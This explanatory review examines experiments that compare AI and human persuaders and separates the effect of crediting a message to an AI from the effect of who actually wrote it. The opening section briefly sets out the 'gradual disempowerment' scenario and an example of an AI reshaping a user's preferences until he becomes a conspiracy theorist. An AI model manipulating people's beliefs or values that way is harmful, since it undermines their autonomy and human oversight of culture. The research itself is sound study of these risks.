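# Comparing AI and Human Persuaders as a Test of Legitimate Influence

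## What is being compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Research on AI persuasion measures how much AI-written text, or a conversation with an AI system, changes what people think. Most of the experiments have a simple design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a partner who argued for it. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes. Some partners were AI systems and others were people, and the researchers did not tell participants which they had.

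A participant might start at 40 and end at 52 after talking to the AI. The 12-point change alone gives little reason for alarm or comfort. People change their minds after talking to canvassers, doctors and friends, and most of those changes trouble nobody. One way to judge this change is to ask whether a human advocate, arguing the same side in the same chat, would have moved her as far. If so, one might conclude that the AI did only what ordinary politics already does.

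### The worry behind the question

Part of the interest in this comparison comes from a fear of slow change. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. In their evolutionary account of culture, which covers beliefs, practices, values, art and media, ideas compete to spread and until now have needed human hosts. That dependence roughly limited the harm an idea could do, because communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to lose out to others, and the ideas disappeared with them. AI systems can increasingly create, select and pass on ideas themselves. As they take over that work, the feedback that kept culture roughly in line with human interests could weaken, and culture could drift without anyone being forced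 to believe anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this version of the scenario and a related one.

Asking people whether they approve of how their views have changed may not reveal such drift, because the influence may also have changed the standard they judge by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Before the change Bob wants never to see such content, and afterward he always wants to see it. No course of action is best by both sets of preferences. Most readers will side with the earlier Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, so the formal description may not settle whose preferences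 should count. A comparison with human persuaders is attractive partly because it avoids this problem. It compares the AI's influence with what people talking to people would have brought about, so it doesn't rely on Bob's preferences from either before or after the change.

### Attitudes, values, sources and channels

In this report, an attitude is how much a person agrees with a particular statement or policy, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. One step on that scale is a percentage point (pp). A value is a lasting commitment about what matters, and it guides many attitudes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) makes a similar distinction, in which values extend beyond specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes usually concern particular ones.

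A person's attitude can change while their values stay the same. A voter who cares above all about poor families may go from opposing a housing policy to supporting it because a chatbot told her something about rents, and still care most about poor families. Values also seem harder to change than attitudes. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of German students, starts from the view that value priorities rarely undergo sudden and sustained change. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that the values a person holds most important are much more stable than the rest.

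This matters because the worry is largely about values, while the evidence is largely about attitudes. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) foresee AI counsellors and companions "influencing who we want to be and to become", which is a deeper influence than changing how someone rates one policy. Surveys blur the distinction further because researchers usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, work, politics and so on, according to a European Social Survey (2023) paper on measuring human values. A 10-point shift on a policy is evidence about an attitude, and drawing a conclusion about anyone's values from it requires a further argument.

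The actual source of a message is the person or AI that produced it, and the stated source is the person or AI that researchers tell the audience produced it. A label-swap experiment keeps the actual source fixed and varies only the stated source, for example by telling half the readers of an AI-written essay that an AI model wrote it and the other half that a policy expert did.

The last term, the matched human channel, means a human persuader or medium made as similar as possible to the AI in content, skill, knowledge of the listener, speed or reach (how many people a persuader actually talks to, and how often). A human channel may match the AI on some of these features but not others. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Nobody can type as fast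 as the AI replied. A researcher can slow the AI down to human speed, or can pick a different human medium, such as a prepared briefing, which delivers hundreds of words at once but cannot respond to the listener. Each choice sets a different human baseline, so the claim that "a person would have done the same" is incomplete without a list of the features the person and the AI share.

### The two-by-two design

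The actual source can be an AI or a human, and so can the stated source, which gives four combinations. Y(actual, stated) is the average attitude shift, from before to after, in the group given that combination. For example, Y(AI, human) is the average shift among people who read an AI's text or talked to an AI while believing the source was human.

Two differences then do most of the work:

- Label effect = Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human). The words come from an AI both times and only the credit changes.
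- Production effect = Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human). The audience believes in a human source both times and only the real producer changes.

Added together, they give the total difference between an openly labeled AI and an openly labeled human, Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human), because the middle term cancels. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| | Stated source: AI | Stated source: human |
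|---|---|---|
| **Actual source: AI** | 9 | 10 |
| **Actual source: human** | not measured | 6 |

The label effect is 9 − 10 = −1. The production effect is 10 − 6 = +4. The total is 9 − 6 = +3.

Suppose a research team runs only the top row. They find a label effect of −1, too small to distinguish from zero in their sample, and report that it makes no difference whether people think the words came from an AI or a human. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that humans would have produced the shift, because the team never tested anything a human wrote. The human cell could hold a 6, a 10 or a 0, and the top row would be the same. A null label effect shows that the audience responds to the words regardless of who is credited, but not whether any person would have written words that work as well.

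Suppose the empty cell, human-written words credited to an AI, had a shift of 4. The label effect on human words would be 4 − 6 = −2, and the production effect under an AI label would be 9 − 4 = +5. The total is still +3, but it splits differently. There is a single "label effect" only if the label has the same effect on AI words as on human ones, and checking that requires all four cells. Some researchers have tested all four, mostly for outcomes other than attitudes. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes an experiment in which Chu and Liu showed readers stories by a person and by ChatGPT, each under true and false labels, and measured how absorbed the readers were.

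Production and label effects can also cancel out. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) measured how heard people felt after receiving a reply to something they had shared. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally judged the AI's replies more supportive than the human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When both were truthfully labeled, the AI and human replies came out equal because the positive production effect offset the negative label effect. Label effects are not always small. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, crediting a chatbot's side of the debate to a human rather than an AI made the drop in belief 5.88 percentage points larger.

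Published experiments cover different parts of the table. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, sort them into those that leave the source unstated, those that label it truthfully, and those that put different labels on the same messages. Truthful labels give the total difference, and different labels on the same messages give the label effect. Leaving the source unstated gives something close to the production effect, though an unlabeled message is not equivalent to one labeled as human. When Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave readers an unlabeled policy message written by AI, 39% thought a human wrote it, 31% thought an AI did, and the rest were unsure.

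### Controls, intervals and equivalence

A participant's second rating can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as having reconsidered the issue or guessed what the researchers hope to find. An active control group does a similar task that involves no persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. In the first study of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, which concerned a smoking ban, the control group read a message on an unrelated subject. Chang and colleagues gave the smokers in their control group an essay on how tobacco plants grow.

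Researchers subtract the control group's shift from the shift in every other group. When they compare an AI with a human persuader, the control shift cancels. In the invented example, (9 − c) − (6 − c) is 3 for any control shift c. But researchers still need the control group to tell whether the human persuaders moved anyone at all. If c were 6, the human persuaders would have had no effect, and the AI would have had an effect of 3 points.

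Every such average comes from a sample and carries uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers repeatedly compute such intervals in valid studies, 95% of them on average will contain the true effect. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval contains the true effect. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misreadings of this sort are common even among people with advanced statistical training. A safer reading is that effect sizes inside the interval fit the data better than those outside it, provided the statistical model is sound.

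When the interval includes zero, the difference is "not significant". That can happen because the true difference is tiny, or because the study was too small to see it. To argue that two persuaders are about equally effective one needs an equivalence test, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, ideally the smallest difference that would matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside it. (The figure is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

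Whether a result counts as equivalence depends on the margin chosen. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The 90% interval is roughly 1.4 points either side of zero, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points but fail one with a margin of 1. Gallegos and colleagues found a label effect of −1.04 points, with a 95% interval from −2.89 to 0.80, and called the persuasive effects under the different labels "nearly equivalent". They reported no equivalence test, had sized the study to detect a 3-point difference, and acknowledged that they might have missed a smaller one. The 90% interval runs from about −2.6 to 0.5, which fits within a margin of 3 points but not 2. Since the messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average,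 a 3-point margin would treat the labels as equivalent even if one of them reduced that shift by nearly a third.

### The parity argument

The reasoning that tempts us in the case of the participant who moved from 40 to 52 can now be set out in full. Call it the parity argument:

1. A matched human channel would have produced the same shift.
2. If that channel had produced it, the shift would have been legitimate.
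3. The difference between an AI source and a human source is not in itself morally relevant.
4. Therefore the shift that the AI produced is legitimate.

Premise 1 is the one that experiments can test most directly, but only if they compare AI-written messages with human-written ones, or AI persuaders with human persuaders in live conversation. Even these experiments have two limits. First, they yield averages, and an AI and a canvasser who each move a group by 6 points on average may have moved different people. Second, "would have produced" can mean that a human advocate could have had this effect if placed in the chat, which a laboratory can check, or that such an advocate would in fact have come along without the AI. Testing the second reading requires knowing what AI persuasion replaces in people's lives, and Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question how often it displaces other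 persuasion and how often it displaces nothing. Field experiments and observation of deployed systems can help here. They can also provide evidence about reach, which matters because premise 1 could hold for each conversation but fail for all of them combined.

Evidence bears on premise 2 only indirectly. Researchers can check whether the claims in a conversation were true, or whether listeners knew they were talking to an advocate, but somebody still has to say which of those things legitimacy requires.

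Premise 3 is a moral claim, so no measured shift in people's views can confirm or refute it. A label-swap experiment comes closest to testing it, because it shows whether the audience's beliefs about the source affected how much their views shifted. If people's views shift just as much when they know an AI wrote the words, a critic cannot say that the shift depended on hiding the source, though the critic can still argue that the source matters for some other reason.

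## The same written message credited to an AI or to a person

Readers who learn that an AI wrote an argument might trust it less, and so be less persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues tested this in July 2024 by giving 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about a public policy and varying only what they said about its author. They told one group that the message came from an expert AI model "trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and a third nothing about the author.

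Each participant saw one of four messages, which argued that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 100-word messages with two expert sources of data and one expert quotation, then corrected its factual errors by hand. The message about college athletes, for example, includes an estimate that the average college football player is worth $178,000 a year.

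Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, because the message had to persuade some people before a label could weaken its effect. To make the label hard to miss, according to an appendix, they had participants pick a number from 1 to 10 to select their "expert AI model" or "policy expert", then showed that number above the text.

### How large a penalty the result rules out

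The messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average. The raw shifts were 10.73 points with the human label, 9.44 with the AI label and 9.35 with no label. After the researchers adjusted for the policy and each person's starting view, the shift with the AI label was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (95% interval for the difference −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference is significant.

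At the unfavorable end of the first interval, crediting the AI would reduce the shift by 2.89 points, or about 30% of the 9.74-point average. The data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that these messages worked mainly because readers thought a person was behind them, but they are compatible with a reduction of 10% or 20%. These percentages may be a little low because the experiment had no control group. If 2 of the 9.74 points would have appeared without any argument, a reduction of 2.89 points would be about 37% of the shift the argument caused.

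The experiment could easily have missed a penalty of 1 or 2 points. The standard error of the label effect was 0.94 points, so the experiment would miss a real penalty of 3 points roughly one time in ten, a penalty of 2 points more than four times in ten, and a penalty of 1 point about eight times in ten. A non-significant result was therefore likely whether the true penalty was zero or 1 point. Even if no penalty existed, researchers using the same design would need around 12,000 participants for an 80% chance of showing that any penalty is smaller than 1 point.

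The null result doesn't seem to come from readers disbelieving the labels. Gallegos and colleagues report that 92.0% of the participants who saw a label believed it, though this generous count includes anyone who had not wondered about the author until the survey asked. When they dropped the 86 people who failed this check, the AI label was 1.82 points behind the human one, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10.

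The full sample is a safer guide than this filtered estimate because it keeps the random assignment intact. Filtering has a rationale, since a label can't affect readers who don't believe it, but it removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who suspect that a "policy expert" is really an AI may be warier readers in general, so removing more of them from one group could make that group look more persuadable than it was. Both estimates point in the same direction, though, and the filtered one is compatible with a loss of more than a third.

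The label's effect may depend on age, but this needs more testing before it can be relied on. Among participants above the median age, the AI label did 3.13 points worse than the human label (interval −5.80 to −0.46). Among younger participants it did 1.14 points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result for older participants held after correcting for the number of subgroups tested. But the direct test of whether the label's effect changes with age was not significant (p = 0.073), and older participants did not respond significantly worse to the AI label than to no label.

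The relevant label comparison depends on the question. Gallegos and colleagues point out that under most proposed labeling rules human-written text would carry no label, so someone assessing such a rule should compare the AI label with no label. The interval for that comparison excludes a loss of more than 1.73 points. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), the same team concludes that labels may improve transparency but may not be enough by themselves, and also suggests media literacy education and reducing the spread of some AI content. The parity argument concerns what the same words would have done coming from a person, so it requires comparing the AI label with the human label.

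### Judgments that labels do change

Labels often affect how people rate a text more than they affect people's own views of a policy. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies of news articles and found that readers rated both the source and the message as slightly less credible under an AI label than under a human one. The AI label lowered credibility more when a human had actually written the article. Gallegos and colleagues tested only AI-written messages, so an AI label might hurt a human-written argument more than their result suggests.

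A much larger difference appeared when the text contained bad reasoning. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, showed 505 Americans 32 news comments each, half of them containing a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. After a short introduction to fallacies, participants rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. The researchers told different groups that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and told a fifth group nothing about the author.

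The fallacious comments received an average rating of 3.35 when labeled "human", 2.53 when labeled "AI" and 2.40 with no label. The ratings for "human with AI assistance" (3.37) and "AI with human assistance" (2.59) were close to those for "human" and "AI" respectively. The sound comments received similar ratings in all five conditions.

The human label raised ratings by almost a full point on a five-point scale, while the AI label left them close to where they stood without any label, so it would be misleading to call the difference an AI penalty. Participants in the two groups with a mainly human author also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they examined the comments less carefully. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label and no label also produced nearly the same result, and the human label a slightly higher one, but that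 gap could easily be chance.

In an experiment with 433 participants, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI authorship lowered the credibility of correct science posts and raised the credibility of false ones. Evidently, an AI label doesn't reduce credibility by a fixed amount regardless of content.

Labels also affect literary judgments. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched a given style. Without labels, people chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time. With true labels the figure fell to 47.8%, and with the labels reversed it rose to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin measure bias as the gap between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points.

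The 13.7-point gap is not directly comparable with the 1.04 points in the policy experiment, because it measures a share of choices rather than movement on a rating scale. When two passages are about equally good, a slight preference is enough to decide the choice. Reversing the labels also helps the AI passage and hurts Queneau's at the same time, so the gap combines both effects. Because the human label named Queneau, some of the gap may reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but all the judges in that version were AI models.

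The difference was much smaller when the human author was unknown. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave readers one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and credited it to Claude, to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", or to nobody. Among the 254 participants they kept, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 for the human label, 4.52 for the AI label and 4.37 for no label. These differences were not significant, but the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size.

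Readers estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. Readers who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more, but ratings did not clearly differ between the two labels. This may be partly because readers disagreed about AI. Those who disliked it were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while those who liked it were not.

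### Why ratings and attitudes can come apart

A reader can think less of a text because an AI wrote it and still be just as persuaded by it. The clearest example is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The participants were 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. Each was shown an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) on a page resembling the BBC News site. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

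The notice lowered confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. Support for the policy barely changed, with a difference of −0.022 on a five-point scale and a standard error of 0.045.

Wang and colleagues suggest that support for basic income reflects stable political leanings, which a single article can hardly shift. Another of their results makes that explanation less convincing, because the choice of article did affect support. Participants who read a one-sided article in favor of basic income supported the policy 0.306 points more than those who read a balanced one, even though they rated their article 0.101 points less accurate.

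The one-sided article's advantage was also about the same with or without the notice. This tests more directly whether the label weakens persuasion, but the estimate is less precise. The interval around the change is wide enough that the notice could have removed about half of the advantage.

The table below shows the differences from several of these experiments as a percentage of each scale's full range. A negative number means the text did worse with the AI label.

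| Outcome | AI label minus human label | AI label minus no label |
|---|---|---|
| Support for four policies (Gallegos and colleagues) | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Support for basic income (Wang and colleagues) | not tested | −0.6 |
| Rated accuracy of policy messages (Gallegos and colleagues) | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Rated accuracy of news article (Wang and colleagues) | not tested | −4.1 |
| Rated logic of fallacious comments (Nahar and colleagues) | −20.5 | 3.3 |
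| Overall rating of short fiction (Todasco and Cesare) | −3.3 | 2.5 |

The two experiments' results are consistent on policy support but differ on accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues' interval for the AI label against no label runs from −2.67 to 1.96, which excludes a drop as large as the one Wang and colleagues found. Gallegos and colleagues' AI label included the word "expert", which may have reassured readers. The BBC-style page in Wang and colleagues' experiment may also have led readers who saw no notice to assume that a journalist had written the article, so the notice may have lowered accuracy ratings more than it would have for an anonymous message.

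Familiarity with AI also seems to reduce the accuracy penalty. The penalty shrank from 0.243 to about 0.083 when Wang and colleagues began by explaining to participants what generative AI is and that news outlets use it.

The split between ratings and attitudes may arise because people use different information to answer the two questions. Someone asked how accurate a text is will consider who wrote it, because authors differ in reliability and she usually can't check the facts herself. If she is asked whether colleges should pay athletes, she may just remember the figure of $178,000, and unless she doubts that figure, it will affect her opinion the same way whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that factual messages tend to persuade regardless of the author. They also cite work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock showing that people's ratings of political messages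 don't necessarily match how much those messages change minds.

AI labels reduced belief more in experiments with images than in one with written messages. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' core claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label reduced the message's effect by about 0.04 standard deviations compared with the human label, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than about 0.11. (These two figures are rough calculations from the published regression.) A picture that looks like a photograph is evidence that something happened, and a viewer who learns that an AI made it loses that evidence. Learning that an AI wrote an argument weakens it much less if the argument rests on published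 statistics.

Huang and Wang's older meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It also found AI agents as persuasive as humans overall, though less effective at changing what people intended to do. The analysis covers many kinds of AI agent, from virtual assistants to robot journalists, so it offers only weak support for a claim about labels on policy arguments.

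### Where the null may not hold

Argument quality is probably the most important limit on these findings. Gallegos and colleagues gave readers fact-checked messages full of statistics, and in Nahar and colleagues' experiment only the flawed comments benefited from a human label. A persuader with a poor case may therefore gain more from posing as a person than one with a good case. Similarly, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, and that strong arguments offset part of the loss. Labels may also matter more for personal appeals, such as a story about losing a parent, because an AI has not lived through the events it describes. Gallegos and colleagues expect a bigger penalty for AI messages that imitate personal, human-sounding appeals.

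Both labels in their experiment also claimed expertise. That keeps the comparison fair, but few real disclosures would call the AI an expert, and readers might respond differently to a plain or skeptical label. The British experiment used a plain notice naming ChatGPT, which also had no detectable effect on support. But that experiment had no group with a human label, so it can't show whether a named human expert would have done better.

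The choice of little-debated policies could bias the result in either direction. On an issue such as abortion, a short message would probably persuade people less to begin with, so a label would have less persuasion to reduce. But people with strong opinions also look for reasons to dismiss the other side, and an AI label would give them one. Participants reported only their attitudes to particular policies, right after reading a single short text, so the experiments can't show how a label would affect a lasting change in someone's values.

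Both policy experiments date from mid-2024, when about half of the British participants who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it. Readers who now use AI every day may ignore a label or have learned to be suspicious of one. The format may also matter, since the human label had a much clearer advantage in the live debates in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*.

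## The same conversation credited to an AI or to a person

In a conversation, a label can change what people write as well as how they judge what they read. Suppose two people hold the same view and receive the same opening message from the same AI model, but one thinks a person wrote it and the other knows it is an AI. The first objects, and the second writes "good point". The model responds to each of them, so from its second message on they are reading different texts. A label-swap experiment can keep every word of a written message the same, but in a conversation it keeps only the model and its instructions the same.

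The effect of labeling a conversation partner as an AI or a person includes how much people trust the words, how they behave toward their partner, and what the model writes in response. Researchers could script every reply in advance, but then the replies wouldn't depend on what the listener wrote. The combined effect is still the relevant one for the parity argument, because a real human persuader would also face whatever resistance people put up against humans.

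### Correcting false beliefs

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another claim that most experts reject. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the model to lower that confidence with facts and evidence. They told some participants that their partner was an AI tool and others that it was an "expert", and they also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

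Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference, alone or in combination (all p values above 0.25).

The published regression gives a rough idea of how large a label effect the experiment could have missed. The difference between the two kinds of belief had a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the standard error for the label should be similar if the label also split the sample roughly in half. A p value above 0.25 then implies an estimated label effect of less than 1.4 points, with a 95% interval that extends to 3.8 points at most. The average drop was about 7.6 points, so the label could still account for up to half of it.

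Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. It favored a model without label or style effects by about 518,000 to 1. The evidence against each effect may be much weaker than that, because the larger model had six extra terms, and odds of 9 to 1 against each would multiply to about the same figure.

The word "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly implied a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people quit the study in the expert group (47.5%) than in the AI group (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that no one who quit had changed their mind.

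*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found the 5.88-point advantage for the human label in a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less need to save face in front of a machine. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had each debate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some participants thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 13 points under the human label and 7 under the AI label.

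The gap may be somewhat inflated because the researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182. If those 87 had lowered their confidence by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap would have been about 4 points. If their confidence had not changed, it would have been less than 2. The gap would have vanished only if they had become about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theories.

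*Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 preprint by Natasha Goel and colleagues, adds a second human label. The 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief, and those in the treatment groups talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. They believed they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their beliefs under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate version. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel's 2025 article about the experiment, gives the example of a participant who first chose the statement that voter fraud was widespread in the 2020 US presidential election and afterward chose the statement that it was not.

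The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not differ significantly from the fellow-respondent label. Goel concludes that believing the AI was a human expert increased belief change, while believing it was ChatGPT did not. Both comparisons use the fellow respondent as the baseline. If certainty had dropped 7 points for the respondent, 8 for ChatGPT and 10 for the expert (invented numbers), only the expert's drop might differ significantly from the respondent's, and the gap between the expert and ChatGPT could still be due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that perceived expertise helps persuasion, and weaker evidence that a supposed human expert persuades more than an openly labeled AI.

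### Arguing less with an AI

Tomaino and Jung found the opposite result when they studied opinions instead of facts. In their experiments, described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others thought they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the side the participant had rejected.

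People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. They used fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. According to Tomaino, this matters because arguing makes people produce reasons for what they already believe. For example, someone who replies that it is easier to get motivated in the morning gives herself another reason to exercise then.

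The explanation that Tomaino offers for the difference is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. The researchers then tested this explanation in three ways:

- They told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Participants argued with it more, and its advantage shrank.
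- They gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage shrank again.
- They replaced the conversation with a one-way message that participants could not answer. The AI label lost its advantage.

These tests are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion, because the researchers changed how much people argued and the advantage changed with it. They don't fully isolate the effect of arguing, though, because telling someone that an AI is open to persuasion may also make it seem less objective or more human. Tomaino gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so they can't be compared with the 5.88 points from the COVID-19 experiment. The one-way result is consistent with Gallegos and colleagues, who found no significant label effect for written policy messages.

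The same pattern may also appear in debates with real human opponents. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants debated either a person or GPT-4 and then guessed which it was. Those who guessed AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position (95% interval: 3% to 83%). But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who have just done badly in an argument may prefer to think they lost to a machine.

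People may also resist an AI less because they expect it to be fair. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, showed people written arguments against their own views. In one experiment, 457 people read the same message about universal healthcare, credited either to ChatGPT or to another participant. They rated ChatGPT as less biased (4.14 against 4.64), more informative (6.16 against 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59). When the human source was an expert, people still rated ChatGPT more favorably on all three measures, and the gap in perceived intent to persuade was wider (5.26 against 6.54).

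In two further experiments, people were more receptive to the opposing view when it came from an AI than when it came from a social media influencer writing about vaccination or an advocacy group writing about gun control. Most readers know that influencers and advocacy groups promote a position, so these results don't imply that people are more open to an AI than to a neutral person. Lu and colleagues also call their evidence preliminary on whether people changed their attitudes, as opposed to being more receptive. Tormala told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the greater openness doesn't depend on whether the information is accurate, so it could help misinformation as easily as correction.

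An AI can also lose its reputation for fairness. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held. A strong warning that ChatGPT favors the other political party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so the drop came from what they believed about this particular AI. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants rated the partner labeled AI as less neutral than the one labeled human, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for a good part of the human label's advantage.

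### Moral judgments

Few researchers have varied the stated source and measured a moral outcome. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, did so in the first of three experiments, though with written advice rather than a conversation. They gave 189 British participants six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each dilemma, favoring either the selfish or the altruistic option. Participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT-4o or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy", and then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

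Judgments differed by about 13 points depending on which option the advice favored. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1), but the effect of the advice did not differ significantly between the two labels. Landes and colleagues describe participants as "equally persuaded", which is stronger than their data support. The effect differed by 2.1 points between the labels, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 11 points either side of that difference. The experiment was unlikely to detect a difference unless one adviser was nearly twice as persuasive as the other.

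In their other two experiments, all the participants knew the adviser was an AI, and the researchers examined why people followed its advice. In the second experiment, 490 people first asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave either useful or absurd answers. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions to a participant who asked about lazy teammates. All the participants then received ordinary advice on a dilemma, and those who had seen absurd answers followed it about as much as the rest. In the third experiment, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, although obviously bad reasons seemed to make it less persuasive.

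Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI one response at a time, accepting advice that seems good enough. They see this as a problem in ethics, where adopting a view because someone said so does less for a person's understanding than weighing the reasons for it. But those two experiments had no human adviser, so we can't tell whether people would have followed Frederick Shields just as readily when he gave no reasons.

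Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a 9-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter judgment if the rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0.

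The paper's title refers to values, but participants judged particular acts, so the study measured attitudes on moral questions. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change in ratings.

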